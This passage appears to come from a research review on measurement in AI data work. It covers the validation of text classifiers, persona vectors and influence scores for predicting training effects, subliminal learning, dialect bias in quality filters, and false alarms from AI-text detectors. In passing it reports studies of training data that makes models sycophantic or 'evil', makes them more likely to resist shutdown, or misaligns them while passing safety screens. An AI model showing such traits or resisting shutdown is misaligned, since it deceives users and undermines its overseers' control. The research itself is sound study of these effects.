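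- *Stability:* do the scores stay the same under small, defensible changes, such as a similar encoder or a reworded prompt?
- *Agreement:* do they match an independent measure of the same thing, such as expert ratings?
- *Distinctness:* can topic, style or length predict the scores, and do the scores add anything to what those nuisances already reveal about human labels?
- *Known groups:* do the agreed high and low examples get different scores?
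- *Prediction:* do the scores predict outcomes that they should predict, and fail to predict ones that they shouldn't?

Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers that measured social concepts in text. Eleven fully documented that their measures were stable, but none fully showed that its measure was distinct from nuisance factors, and only one fully met the standard for prediction. Li and colleagues recommend that other raters independently repeat the coding. Still, the pattern is plausible, because stability is by far the easiest of the three to test.

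Li and colleagues tested their gratitude classifier for stability and distinctness. Stability was good, with single versions of the set-up agreeing at 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On distinctness, length and style explained only 2% of the variance in the scores, but topic explained 78%. They treat the topic result as a sign that the classifier is largely measuring a nuisance variable.

That conclusion depends on what counts as topic. They represented topic by the words in each comment, weighted by how distinctive they are, and those words include "thanks". Saying thanks is a large part of expressing gratitude, so some of the 78% is gratitude itself. The topic, length and style variables together ranked a grateful comment above another comment 96.6% of the time. Adding the classifier's score raised this to 98.3%, which halves the errors. The test for distinctness is useful, but researchers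 have to make sure that their nuisance variables don't include what they want to measure.

### Neutral texts written by a model

For the second phase, Li and colleagues propose *counterfactual neutralization*. A language model rewrites each text to remove the property of interest while keeping everything else, and the measure becomes the difference between the two scores:

Ĉ = f(e_obs) − f(e_base),

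where e_obs is the embedding of the original text, e_base is the embedding of the neutral version and f is the scoring rule. To measure the novelty of a scientific abstract, for instance, the model would remove the claims of novelty but keep the topic. Whatever the topic adds to the score should then cancel.

It cancels only if the model changes nothing else. Suppose the original text scores c + z, where c is the wanted property and z is the contribution of nuisances. A perfect rewrite scores z, and the difference is c. A real rewrite might leave a fraction r of the property in place and change the nuisance part by s, so that it scores rc + z + s. The difference is then

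Ĉ = (1 − r)c − s.

If r and s are the same for every text, all the scores shrink and shift together, which does little harm to comparisons. But r and s can easily vary between groups. For example, a hostility measure might wrongly add 0.3 to posts written in a particular dialect. If the rewriting model turns everything into standard English, the neutral version of a dialect post loses that 0.3, so s is −0.3. For posts already in standard English, s is 0. The corrected score therefore still rates dialect posts 0.3 too high, although the researcher believes the rewriting has removed this bias. If the model also softens some groups' posts more thoroughly than others', r will vary too.

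Li and colleagues did not use neutralization in their gratitude example, so they offer no evidence of how large these errors are in practice. Their protocol does recommend varying the neutralization prompt to see whether the scores change. That would reveal rewrites that depend on the prompt's wording, but not changes that the model makes under every prompt, such as switching to standard English. Using rewriting models from different developers would help only if the models don't all make the same changes.

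A blank test would be more direct. Researchers could take posts that people agree contain no hostility, some in the dialect and some in standard English, and have the model neutralize them. The difference should be zero for both groups. In the example it would be 0.3 for the dialect posts, equal to the bias that neutralization was supposed to remove.

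## Using a model's activations to predict what training data will do to it

The measurements so far have mostly been of properties of the text itself, such as hostility or gratitude. But developers choosing training data often want to know how a model will change if they train it on that text. In the Tulu-3 example, the share of training answers that contain "I hope it is correct" is a property of the text, while Tulu-3's habit of writing the phrase is an effect of that text on one particular model.

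For a dataset D and a model M, the training effect on some behavior is

E = p(M_D) − p(M),

where p(M) is the share of M's answers to a fixed set of test questions that show the behavior, and M_D is the model after training on D. E depends on the model, the training method and the test questions, so anyone who reports it has to specify all three.

Suppose a reader model associates a dialect with hostility, so that a polite post in the dialect produces activations like those for an insult. The activations are then a poor measure of the post's hostility. But if a developer plans to train that same model on such posts, they may still help predict the effect of training, because learning to write in the dialect could also make the model more hostile. When predicting the effect of training, a reader model's unusual association is an error only if the model being trained doesn't share it.

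The training effect also has a reference value that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text, because a developer can train the model and count how often the effect appears. Doing this for every candidate dataset is expensive, so people try to predict the result. The reference value has errors too, since a judge usually does the counting and training is noisy. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) found in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that some datasets did not reproduce their effect when the same model was trained on them again.

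### Persona vectors

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on insecure computer code can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which they called *emergent misalignment*. Later that year, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They used these vectors to find fine-tuning data that would give a model such a trait. The method can start from just a plain description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

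Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the construction, which makes up the first four steps below. The fifth applies the vector to training data:

1. Write instructions that bring out the trait and others that suppress it, such as "evil" and "harmless" versions of a character.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction.
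3. Have a judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and keep only the answers that pass both thresholds.
4. Average the activations at one layer over each answer's tokens, then over all the answers in each group, and subtract one group's average from the other's. The result is the persona vector v.
5. For a training example with prompt x and answer y, have the model write its own answer y′ to the same prompt, and calculate the *projection difference* s = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)], where a is the average activation.

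The model's own answer matters because a model has little to learn from text it would have written anyway. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8). Training answer A has activations (2, 3), and the model's own answer has (1, 0). Training answer B has activations (4, 3), and the model's own answer has (4, 2). Projecting only the training answers onto v gives 3.6 for A and 4.8 for B, so B looks more dangerous. Subtracting the projections of the model's own answers leaves 3.0 for A and 0.8 for B, so A should change the model more.

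*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) shows that this score is a rough approximation to an *influence function*, which takes more compute to calculate. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. If we ignore the curvature of the training loss, the influence of an example on the trait is, up to sign, vᵀMg, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations and M describes how far a change learned on the training example carries over to a test question. Replacing M with the identity matrix and g with the difference between the two answers' activations gives the projection difference.

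Dropping M also removes the test question from the score. A piece of bad medical advice then gets the same score whether the developer is worried about medical questions or cooking questions, even though training on it might affect the model's answers to the two very differently.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B by removing data and retraining. Each of their four datasets was half harmless and half faulty, with the faulty data including bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting, and training on only the most influential ones amplified it. The full calculation worked best, but the projection difference often did about as well as a standard influence function, in 142 seconds per 1,000 examples rather than 1,161. These results are good evidence that the scores track the training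 effect, but weaker evidence that activations are necessary, because an ordinary judge could probably have spotted much of the bad medical advice by reading it.

### The judge inside the instrument

A persona vector depends partly on the judge that selects the answers used to define it. If the judge counts a warm tone as forgiveness, the vector will point toward a warm tone. Researchers often use a judge again to measure the trait after training or steering (adding the vector to a model's activations while it writes). If they use the same judge both times, a vector for the wrong trait can appear to work.

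Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found a case like this. They built a vector for forgiveness in Qwen 2.5-7B and used it to steer the model in games about sharing money. GPT-4.1-mini both selected the examples and rated the results. In a game where the other player had previously betrayed the model's trust, stronger steering raised the forgiveness ratings but made the model's choices less forgiving. The model talked about rebuilding confidence while sending only about $30. Sun and Zhang acknowledge that their use of GPT-4.1-mini as a judge may be circular. They could detect the problem because they also recorded the amounts of money. Most studies of traits have no equivalent measure.

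Some models refuse to produce the examples. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, built vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Because gpt-oss-20b would not write "evil" answers, there were none to average for that trait's vector. A vector from a fine-tuned variant of gpt-oss-20b still worked in the original. A developer with a well-behaved model may therefore have to take the vector for the most important trait from another model. Zeng and colleagues also used gpt-oss-20b to judge its own answers, after checking it against GPT-4.1-mini on answers from a third model. In that check, the two judges gave similar patterns for three traits.

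### A preference hidden in numbers

The two measurands differ most sharply in *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They kept only the replies made up entirely of numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of them. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it often named the teacher's.

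A screen that finds no wolves in these lists describes the text accurately, but can be badly wrong as a prediction of what training on them will do. In one version of the experiment, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 97.9% after training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves.

That figure depends heavily on how the student is trained and tested. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on whose capacity depends on its rank. They got 97.9% at rank 8, when every training example and test question came after an instruction that introduced the model as ChatGPT. With Qwen's default instruction, the highest figure was 50.4%, at rank 32, and rank 2 gave only 1.0%. Removing the default instruction for the test lowered the rank-32 result to 12.9%. When they trained all the weights, the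 effect disappeared. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo did find it with all weights trained, but in a much smaller model. The effect may also need a lot of data, since demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of examples (*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, 2026).

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, which they calculate as a difference of means, like a persona vector. The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same original weights learns to imitate those numbers by acquiring a similar shift, which in those weights also produces a liking for cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher's activations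 while it wrote the numbers, the data lost nearly all its effect. Across 16 animals, the ones whose direction could steer the model were mostly the ones that students learned to prefer.

This explanation suggests that the effect should be much weaker between unrelated models, which may represent cats in a different direction. Cloud and colleagues had found it mainly between models with the same starting point. Tang and colleagues tested this with many small models, mostly versions of Pythia-160M. They counted how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student, and calculated the median increase among those students:

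| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

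A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but without it the effect is usually small. The medians overstate the typical effect between different models because they leave out the students that did not exceed the controls. Rare exceptions included an increase of 61 points between models with different weights and data order. The advantage of a shared starting point disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from its finished text.

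The numbers do contain a trace that a human reader wouldn't notice. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. The random numbers kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A simple count could therefore show that something about such data is unusual, but not that it has to do with an animal.

### Predictions from the model's own activations

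Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict such effects without training. They ran the training examples through the original model and averaged the activations at each example's last token. They then added that average, scaled by a factor α, to the model's activations while it answered test questions. Computing the average doesn't require a list of suspected traits, as building persona vectors does, but someone still has to choose the test questions.

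Their datasets looked harmless but shifted a model's preferences. A keyword search and GPT-4o, asked to judge the content, detected nothing in any of them. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as the share of answers that named the target:

| Target | Before training | After training | Predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
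| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |

The method predicted the right direction for three of the four targets and a reasonable size for two. It greatly understated the effect for Reagan. It predicted that the preference for New York would increase, but the preference collapsed. Training on ordinary data also reduced it, to 0.8%, so the collapse probably had little to do with the hidden content.

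These are also not quite predictions, because Wang and colleagues reported the best result from values of α between 0 and 8. In the Reagan test, a value of 3 was enough to make the model produce repetitive nonsense. A developer who doesn't know the outcome would have to fix α in advance, for example by calibrating it on datasets whose effects are known. Even so, the activations gave some warning where neither text screen did.

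Newer models are better at predicting effects from the text alone. Ye and colleagues showed 64 datasets to 21 machine-learning researchers and to GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked which of eight behaviors training on each dataset would cause. Most datasets caused several, so a random guess was right half the time. The researchers were right in 63% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 86%. But 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist being shut down, so always giving that answer would have done slightly better than the researchers. When only the behavior each dataset was meant to cause counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

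Screening training data with a frontier model is thus useful but not sufficient. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

### Reading the data with a different model

Auditors often can't use the model that a developer will train, so they analyze the data with another one. Blank and colleagues tested whether trait vectors work across models, using Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They steered each model with its own vector for a trait and checked whether text from a teacher with that trait became easier to predict. It did, fairly reliably, when the text came from the same model. But steering OLMo with its vectors made numbers generated by Qwen harder to predict, and didn't make Qwen's ordinary text about the trait any easier to predict. With two variants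 of OLMo 3, steering either one made the other's text easier to predict.

The best model for predicting what a dataset will do to a model is the one that will be trained on it, or a close relative. Suppose one copy of Qwen has written a dataset and another copy will train on it. An auditor who uses OLMo's activations might find nothing, although the effect is large. If OLMo will train on it instead, an auditor who uses Qwen's activations might raise a false alarm. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features to forecast what a dataset will teach, so the choice of model matters more there than when the aim is to find a visible property. Jiang and colleagues, for example, could find "I hope it is correct" with a much larger Llama model because any competent model could detect the phrase.

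With ordinary text, most effects do carry over between models. Ye and colleagues had identified a behavior that each of 6,575 small datasets made more common in Qwen3-1.7B, and then fine-tuned five other Qwen and Llama models on each dataset. For 72% of the datasets, the same behavior became significantly more common in all five. The share was 84% when other language models had predicted the effect from the text, but 53% when none had. One model is therefore least dependable as a substitute for another when the effect is also hard to predict from the text. These shares count any significant increase, so they don't show that the effects were equally large.

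The activations can also come from an earlier version of the same model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from 17 checkpoints saved during OLMo-3-7B's initial training. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of that training. The earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could steer the finished chat model toward the corresponding trait.

Steering is an easier test of a vector than scoring data. If the activation differences between the training answers and the model's own answers were spread evenly in all directions, scores from two vectors with a cosine of 0.3 would have a correlation of only 0.3. An old vector could then reliably push a model toward "evil" and still rank the training examples quite differently from a new one. Real activations are not spread evenly, so the correlation could be higher or lower. Extracting a new vector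 avoids the problem and takes only a few hundred answers.

Checkpoints of the same model can also differ in how easily they learn. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, training on numbers generated by one Pythia checkpoint affected later checkpoints more than the checkpoint that generated them. Testing a dataset on an early version of a model might therefore understate its effect on the final version.

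Even with the right model, a direction may work only for the kind of text it came from. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained probes for deception and sycophancy on one dataset at a time and tested them on others, using two small Llama models. Probes on the full activations often failed on new datasets. The researchers then reduced each activation to three numbers, its positions along the three main directions in which a set of persona vectors varied. This improved most results on new datasets but worsened some on the training dataset, as one would expect if the reduction removed features specific to that dataset.

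The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and probes trained on one group did poorly on the other. "Sycophancy" may therefore cover at least two behaviors with different directions in a model's activations. If so, a persona vector built from flattering answers could miss training data that teaches a model to agree with false claims.

### How far a behavior spreads

The projection difference leaves out the test question, so a developer needs some other way to estimate how far a behavior will spread beyond the subject of the training data. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a fairly simple pattern. They fine-tuned five models on answers that were unsafe or sycophantic, varying the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings. Let p_in be the share of such answers on the training subject, such as medicine, and p_out the share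 on another subject, such as home repairs. Then

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve, and α and β are fitted to each pair of subjects. With all layers trained, the five models lay close to a single line for each pair.

A developer can use this as a calibration in the metrological sense by measuring several trained models, fitting the line, and using it to predict the next model's behavior on home repairs from its behavior on medicine. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model from the other four, the median R² (the share of variation that the line explains) was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe answers. OLMo-3-7B was one exception, with a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

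Changing which layers are trained also changes the line for unsafe answers. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 31% of home-repair questions, and further training raises the medical share to 84%. The home-repair share would rise to 55% with a slope of 0.63 and to 45% with a slope of 0.37. A developer who fits the line to models with all layers trained and then switches to training only the last layers would need to refit it.

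## What quality filters and AI-text detectors do to real text

Scoring a training example with a persona vector is far too slow for billions of web pages, because the model must first write its own answer. To choose pages for a model's initial training, developers instead use *quality filters*, fast programs that score each page and discard those below a cut-off. AI-text detectors score a text for signs that a machine wrote it. A systematic error in either can harm a group of writers, whose text may be left out of the training data or wrongly attributed to a machine.

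### How a quality filter scores a page

Many filters are classifiers that recognize favored sources. The developer picks a small collection of trusted text, such as Wikipedia, and trains a classifier to tell it apart from a random sample of the web. The pages that look most like the trusted text get the highest scores. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier of this kind gives page x the score

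s(x) = p_T(x) / (p_T(x) + p_W(x)),

where p_T(x) is how common such a page is in the trusted collection and p_W(x) how common it is on the web. Suppose short biographies make up 4% of both, while geometry proofs make up 1% of the trusted collection and 0.1% of the web. Biographies score 0.5 and proofs 0.91, although the trusted collection contains four times as many biographies. The filter rewards a page for being unusual on the web as well as for resembling the trusted text.

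A *perplexity filter* instead discards pages that a language model, often a small one trained on Wikipedia, predicts poorly. Suppose the model gives each word of a four-word sentence a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. If the writer uses a dialect form and one of those probabilities falls to 1/64, the perplexity doubles to 8, although the sentence may be just as clear and informative.

Other filters copy a large model's ratings into a small classifier. The best-known example produced FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from a huge collection of web pages called FineWeb. Llama 3 70B rated the educational content of a sample of pages, and a classifier that works on embeddings learned to predict those ratings. Imagine a forum post in which a mechanic explains, in dialect, how to bleed a car's brakes:

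1. A program extracts the post's text from the web page.
2. A language filter estimates the probability that the text is English. A low estimate ends the process here.
3. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers.
4. The small classifier combines those numbers into a predicted rating, say 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 5.
5. If the cut-off is 3, the filter discards the post.

The post's score of 2.7 comes from the classifier, not directly from Llama. The post could have scored 2.7 because it isn't very educational, because Llama rates explanations in dialect lower, or because the classifier was trained on few such posts and treats their wording as a sign of idle chat. The second reason is plausible, since *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that the closely related Llama 3.1 70B associates dialect writers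 with words like "uneducated".

A strict cut-off magnifies the effect of a small bias. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so that 6.7% of pages reach a cut-off of 3. If one group's equally good pages all score 0.3 points too low, only 3.6% of them pass, and the filter removes nearly half of the group's pages that it should have kept.

### Sixteen filters and African American Language

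In 2021, before today's filters, Jesse Dodge and colleagues showed that a list of banned words disproportionately removed African American English from C4, a widely used training collection. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 work by Suchin Gururangan and colleagues on how developers' values influence the definition of quality.

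*Data Caricatures* (2025), by Deas, Vente and colleagues, reports the broadest test of newer filters. They define African American Language (AAL) as a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, such as "He be driving" for a habitual action. They compare it with White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia. Using a dialect classifier, they found AAL in 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in most of the training collections they examined. By their counts, C4's word list had removed about 8% of all documents and 37% of the AAL documents.

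FineWeb-Edu had the lowest share of AAL, at 0.0009%, compared with about 0.03% in a sample of FineWeb. Subject matter could explain much of this thirtyfold drop. Most of the AAL pages in C4 whose websites Deas and colleagues could categorize came from entertainment sites, and a filter for educational content should remove song lyrics in any dialect.

They then ran 16 filters on more than 235,000 web texts, with an equal number from each variety. The dialect classifier had assigned each text to its variety with a probability of at least 0.8. Seven of the filters recognize text from favored sources, five prompt a language model directly, and the others are a perplexity filter, a language filter, a toxicity filter and the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Thirteen of the 16 gave AAL texts lower scores on average, including the language and toxicity filters. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers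 trained to recognize Wikipedia, but at least two of the other three filters that used Wikipedia scored AAL lower, so using it doesn't generally prevent lower scores for AAL.

These results compare average scores, so they don't show how many texts each filter would discard at a given cut-off. A more serious problem is the dialect classifier, which was developed on tweets. Three native speakers of AAL read texts from C4 that it had labelled as AAL. In the two classifier score ranges above 0.8, they found features of AAL in only 31% and 23% of the texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. If the texts in the filter test were similar, some of the 13 filters may have been correctly removing junk. The AAL texts were also about a third shorter on average, and length can affect a filter's score.

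A second experiment used texts whose origin was more certain: transcribed conversations, rap lyrics and tweets. Eleven filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. Most filters therefore score different kinds of AAL very differently. But the experiment had no matching texts in White Mainstream English, so it can't show whether the filters penalize the dialect itself. Researchers would need the same content in both varieties to test that. Bui and colleagues used this approach to test language models on German dialects.

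Keeping more of the AAL on the web would not automatically represent its speakers well. The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features were probably not written by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect.

### What filters for harmful text remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured the effect of seven filters on text about different people. Five aim to remove harmful text, and two are quality filters that developers have expected to remove some of it as well. The researchers took five samples of about 100,000 English web pages and found the people named in them, about 128,000 mentions per sample. They looked up each person's gender and origin in a database built mainly from Wikidata. "Postcolonial" in the table covers people from former colonies as well as minorities such as African Americans.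 The figures are the percentages of mentions that each filter removed:

| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText (toxicity) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
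| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Resemblance to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

C4's list, FastText and profanity-check removed mentions of women about two to four times as often as mentions of men from the same background, partly because these filters target sexual content. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, although it wasn't among the five most common for Western women overall. The two quality filters removed far more text and affected men more.

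The filters also flag different text as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged. Some flags are plainly mistakes, such as "married to", which was one of the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list.

The quality filters kept a larger share of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful than of sentences overall. The one based on Reddit kept 69% of flagged sentences but 55% of all sentences, so flagged sentences were about a quarter more common after filtering. The Wikipedia filter kept over 90% of flagged sentences and 85% of all sentences. The flags are too unreliable for the exact figures to mean much, but the results don't support the idea that filtering for quality also makes data safer.

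The study counted mentions of people well known enough to be in a database. It doesn't show whether the filters treat pages written by women differently from pages written by men.

### Better models from text unlike the ideal

Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether filters that recognize a trusted collection find more text like it, as developers assume. They filtered RedPajama-v2, a large web collection, using each of several trusted collections, and trained small models on the results. With most of the trusted collections, stricter filtering improved the models' scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but beyond some point it also made them worse at predicting the trusted text. With two of the collections, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on unfiltered data.

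The score formula explains how both can happen. The filter favors pages that are unlike the rest of the web, so it matches only the part of the trusted collection that is also unlike the web. The researchers divided KnowledgePile into ten groups by score. Stricter filtering kept improving predictions for the top group, which was also closest to the science questions, but made them much worse for the bottom group. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these filters help mainly by removing bad text.

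The scores also depended on length, which is irrelevant to quality. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages, so the classifier learned to give short pages high scores. Requiring a minimum length for the OpenOrca texts did not remove this preference. It disappeared only when the researchers also matched the lengths of the ordinary web pages in the classifier's training data. The classifier showed no such preference when KnowledgePile was the trusted collection. Length is therefore an influence quantity whose effect depends on the trusted collection.

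They also checked whether the filter's scores behave like a measure of quality. When they degraded text by shuffling the words of some documents, models trained on cleaner mixtures usually did better even on the dirtier ones. The filter's scores showed no such pattern. For some groups of pages, including the top-scoring 5%, models trained on pages with middling scores predicted the group's text better than models trained on the group itself.

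### The defense that the model improves

Many developers would reply that a filter is justified if it produces a better model. This is reasonable, and it changes what the filter is supposed to measure from the quality of a page to the effect of training on it. On this view, it doesn't matter that the selected text is unlike Wikipedia.

However, that effect depends on the test questions. Suppose a filter raises accuracy by 4 points on questions in standard English and lowers it by 10 points on questions in a dialect. If 5% of the test questions are in the dialect, average accuracy still rises by 3.3 points. If none are, it rises by 4 points and the test doesn't detect the loss. Deas and colleagues say that the benchmarks that guide model development are unlikely to contain AAL, so a higher score on those benchmarks can't show that a filter is harmless to AAL speakers.

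The choice of benchmark also shapes the filter. In Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments, the trusted collection that most improved ARC-Easy scores was ARC-Easy itself, and no collection was best for every benchmark. A developer who keeps the filter with the highest score is partly selecting text that resembles the test. Filtering can also hurt performance on tasks that few developers check. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, which found that removing toxic text from training data made models worse at recognizing toxicity.

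### Detectors and non-native writers

Many AI-text detectors also use perplexity, but they treat predictable text as a sign that a machine wrote it, whereas a perplexity filter treats it as good. Detectors can therefore mistake the work of people writing in a second language with a limited vocabulary for machine text, because their word choices tend to be predictable.

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes the results. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, and almost none of the American ones. The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. When the researchers had ChatGPT reword the TOEFL essays to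 sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged fewer of them. When the words in the American essays were simplified, the detectors flagged more of them.

The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison between the two groups of students, because the groups also differed in age and in what they were writing about. It also implies that a student could avoid being falsely accused of using AI by having ChatGPT rewrite an essay the student wrote alone.

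Newer tests of freely available detectors still find gaps. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, tested four of them on human-written texts from different groups. These are the shares that each detector wrongly classified as machine-written:

| Detector | Essays by English learners | Essays by other students | African American English | Standard American English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
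| Desklib | 23% | 15% | 80% | 65% |
| E5-small | 80% | 76% | 29% | 3% |
| Radar | 37% | 35% | 48% | 28% |
| ZipPy | 83% | 77% | 2% | 1% |

All four detectors made more mistakes on writing by English learners and on African American English, although the dialect samples came from different collections and may differ in subject. The kind of text mattered even more for some detectors. ZipPy flagged around 80% of the essays and almost none of the dialect texts. Error rates this high would make most of these detectors unusable even if the rates were the same for every group.

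*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) uses 135,389 documents by non-native writers from an English editing service, each paired with a native-speaking editor's corrected version. Both versions have the same author and content, so a change in a detector's score must come from the editing. On documents from before ChatGPT, editing the English to sound more natural lowered the share that the detector MAGE wrongly flagged as AI-written from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised the share that Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged from 25.2% to 31.6%.

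Park and colleagues tested 13 detectors, which wrongly flagged between 0% and 100% of unedited documents. These extremes are weak evidence of how well the detectors could work, because Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the cut-off for all of them. They included no commercial detectors and had no native writers for comparison.

### What has changed with commercial detectors

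The best commercial detectors now flag far less human writing as AI-generated. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human-written texts from a public benchmark, though a sample that small is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), by Visokay, Pan and colleagues, reports a much larger check, in which Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages collected before 2022, when there was very little machine-written text on the web.

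It is less clear whether the gap between groups has closed. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which essays by English learners were more likely to be flagged across 16 systems. But *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites evidence that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers. Turnitin, which sells a detector, found a significant gap only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). That paper also mentions anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI.

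A very low overall false-alarm rate limits how much the rates for different groups can differ, but not by much for a small group. If both pages that Pangram 4 flagged came from a group that wrote 1% of the sample, that group's false-alarm rate would be 1%, a hundred times the overall rate.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which verdicts count as an accusation. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on university applications from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled an essay "AI", but false alarms were noticeably more common when "mixed" verdicts also counted. Applicants submit several essays, and each adds to the risk. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per essay and errors are independent, an applicant with five essays has a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm.

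For many non-native writers, the main risk may now come from how institutions define AI writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of research abstracts with light AI edits, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. These flags are correct if the aim is to detect any use of AI, but they are false accusations if the rules allow students to translate or correct their own work with AI, as many English learners do. The flags are also a poor way to catch people who are trying to cheat, because more than 96% of the AI rewrites that the two detectors had caught went undetected after another tool made the text sound more human.

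### Why one correction cannot serve two groups

Visokay and colleagues set out to measure how much of the web is now machine-written. Their main detector was a smaller, open version of Pangram that was practical to run on 5.1 million pages. They set its cut-off to give a 1% false-alarm rate on benchmark texts. Web pages from before 2022 serve as a check on that rate, since almost none of them should be machine-written. The detector flagged 4.5% of those written only in English and 28.5% of those in English and another language.

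It might seem enough to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction with the average error rates. Suppose there are equally many English and bilingual pages, 20% of each are machine-written, and the detector catches 72% of those in both groups. With the two measured false-alarm rates, it flags 18.0% of the English pages and 37.2% of the bilingual ones. The average false-alarm rate is 16.5%, so the correction with that average is

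(raw share − 0.165) / (0.72 − 0.165).

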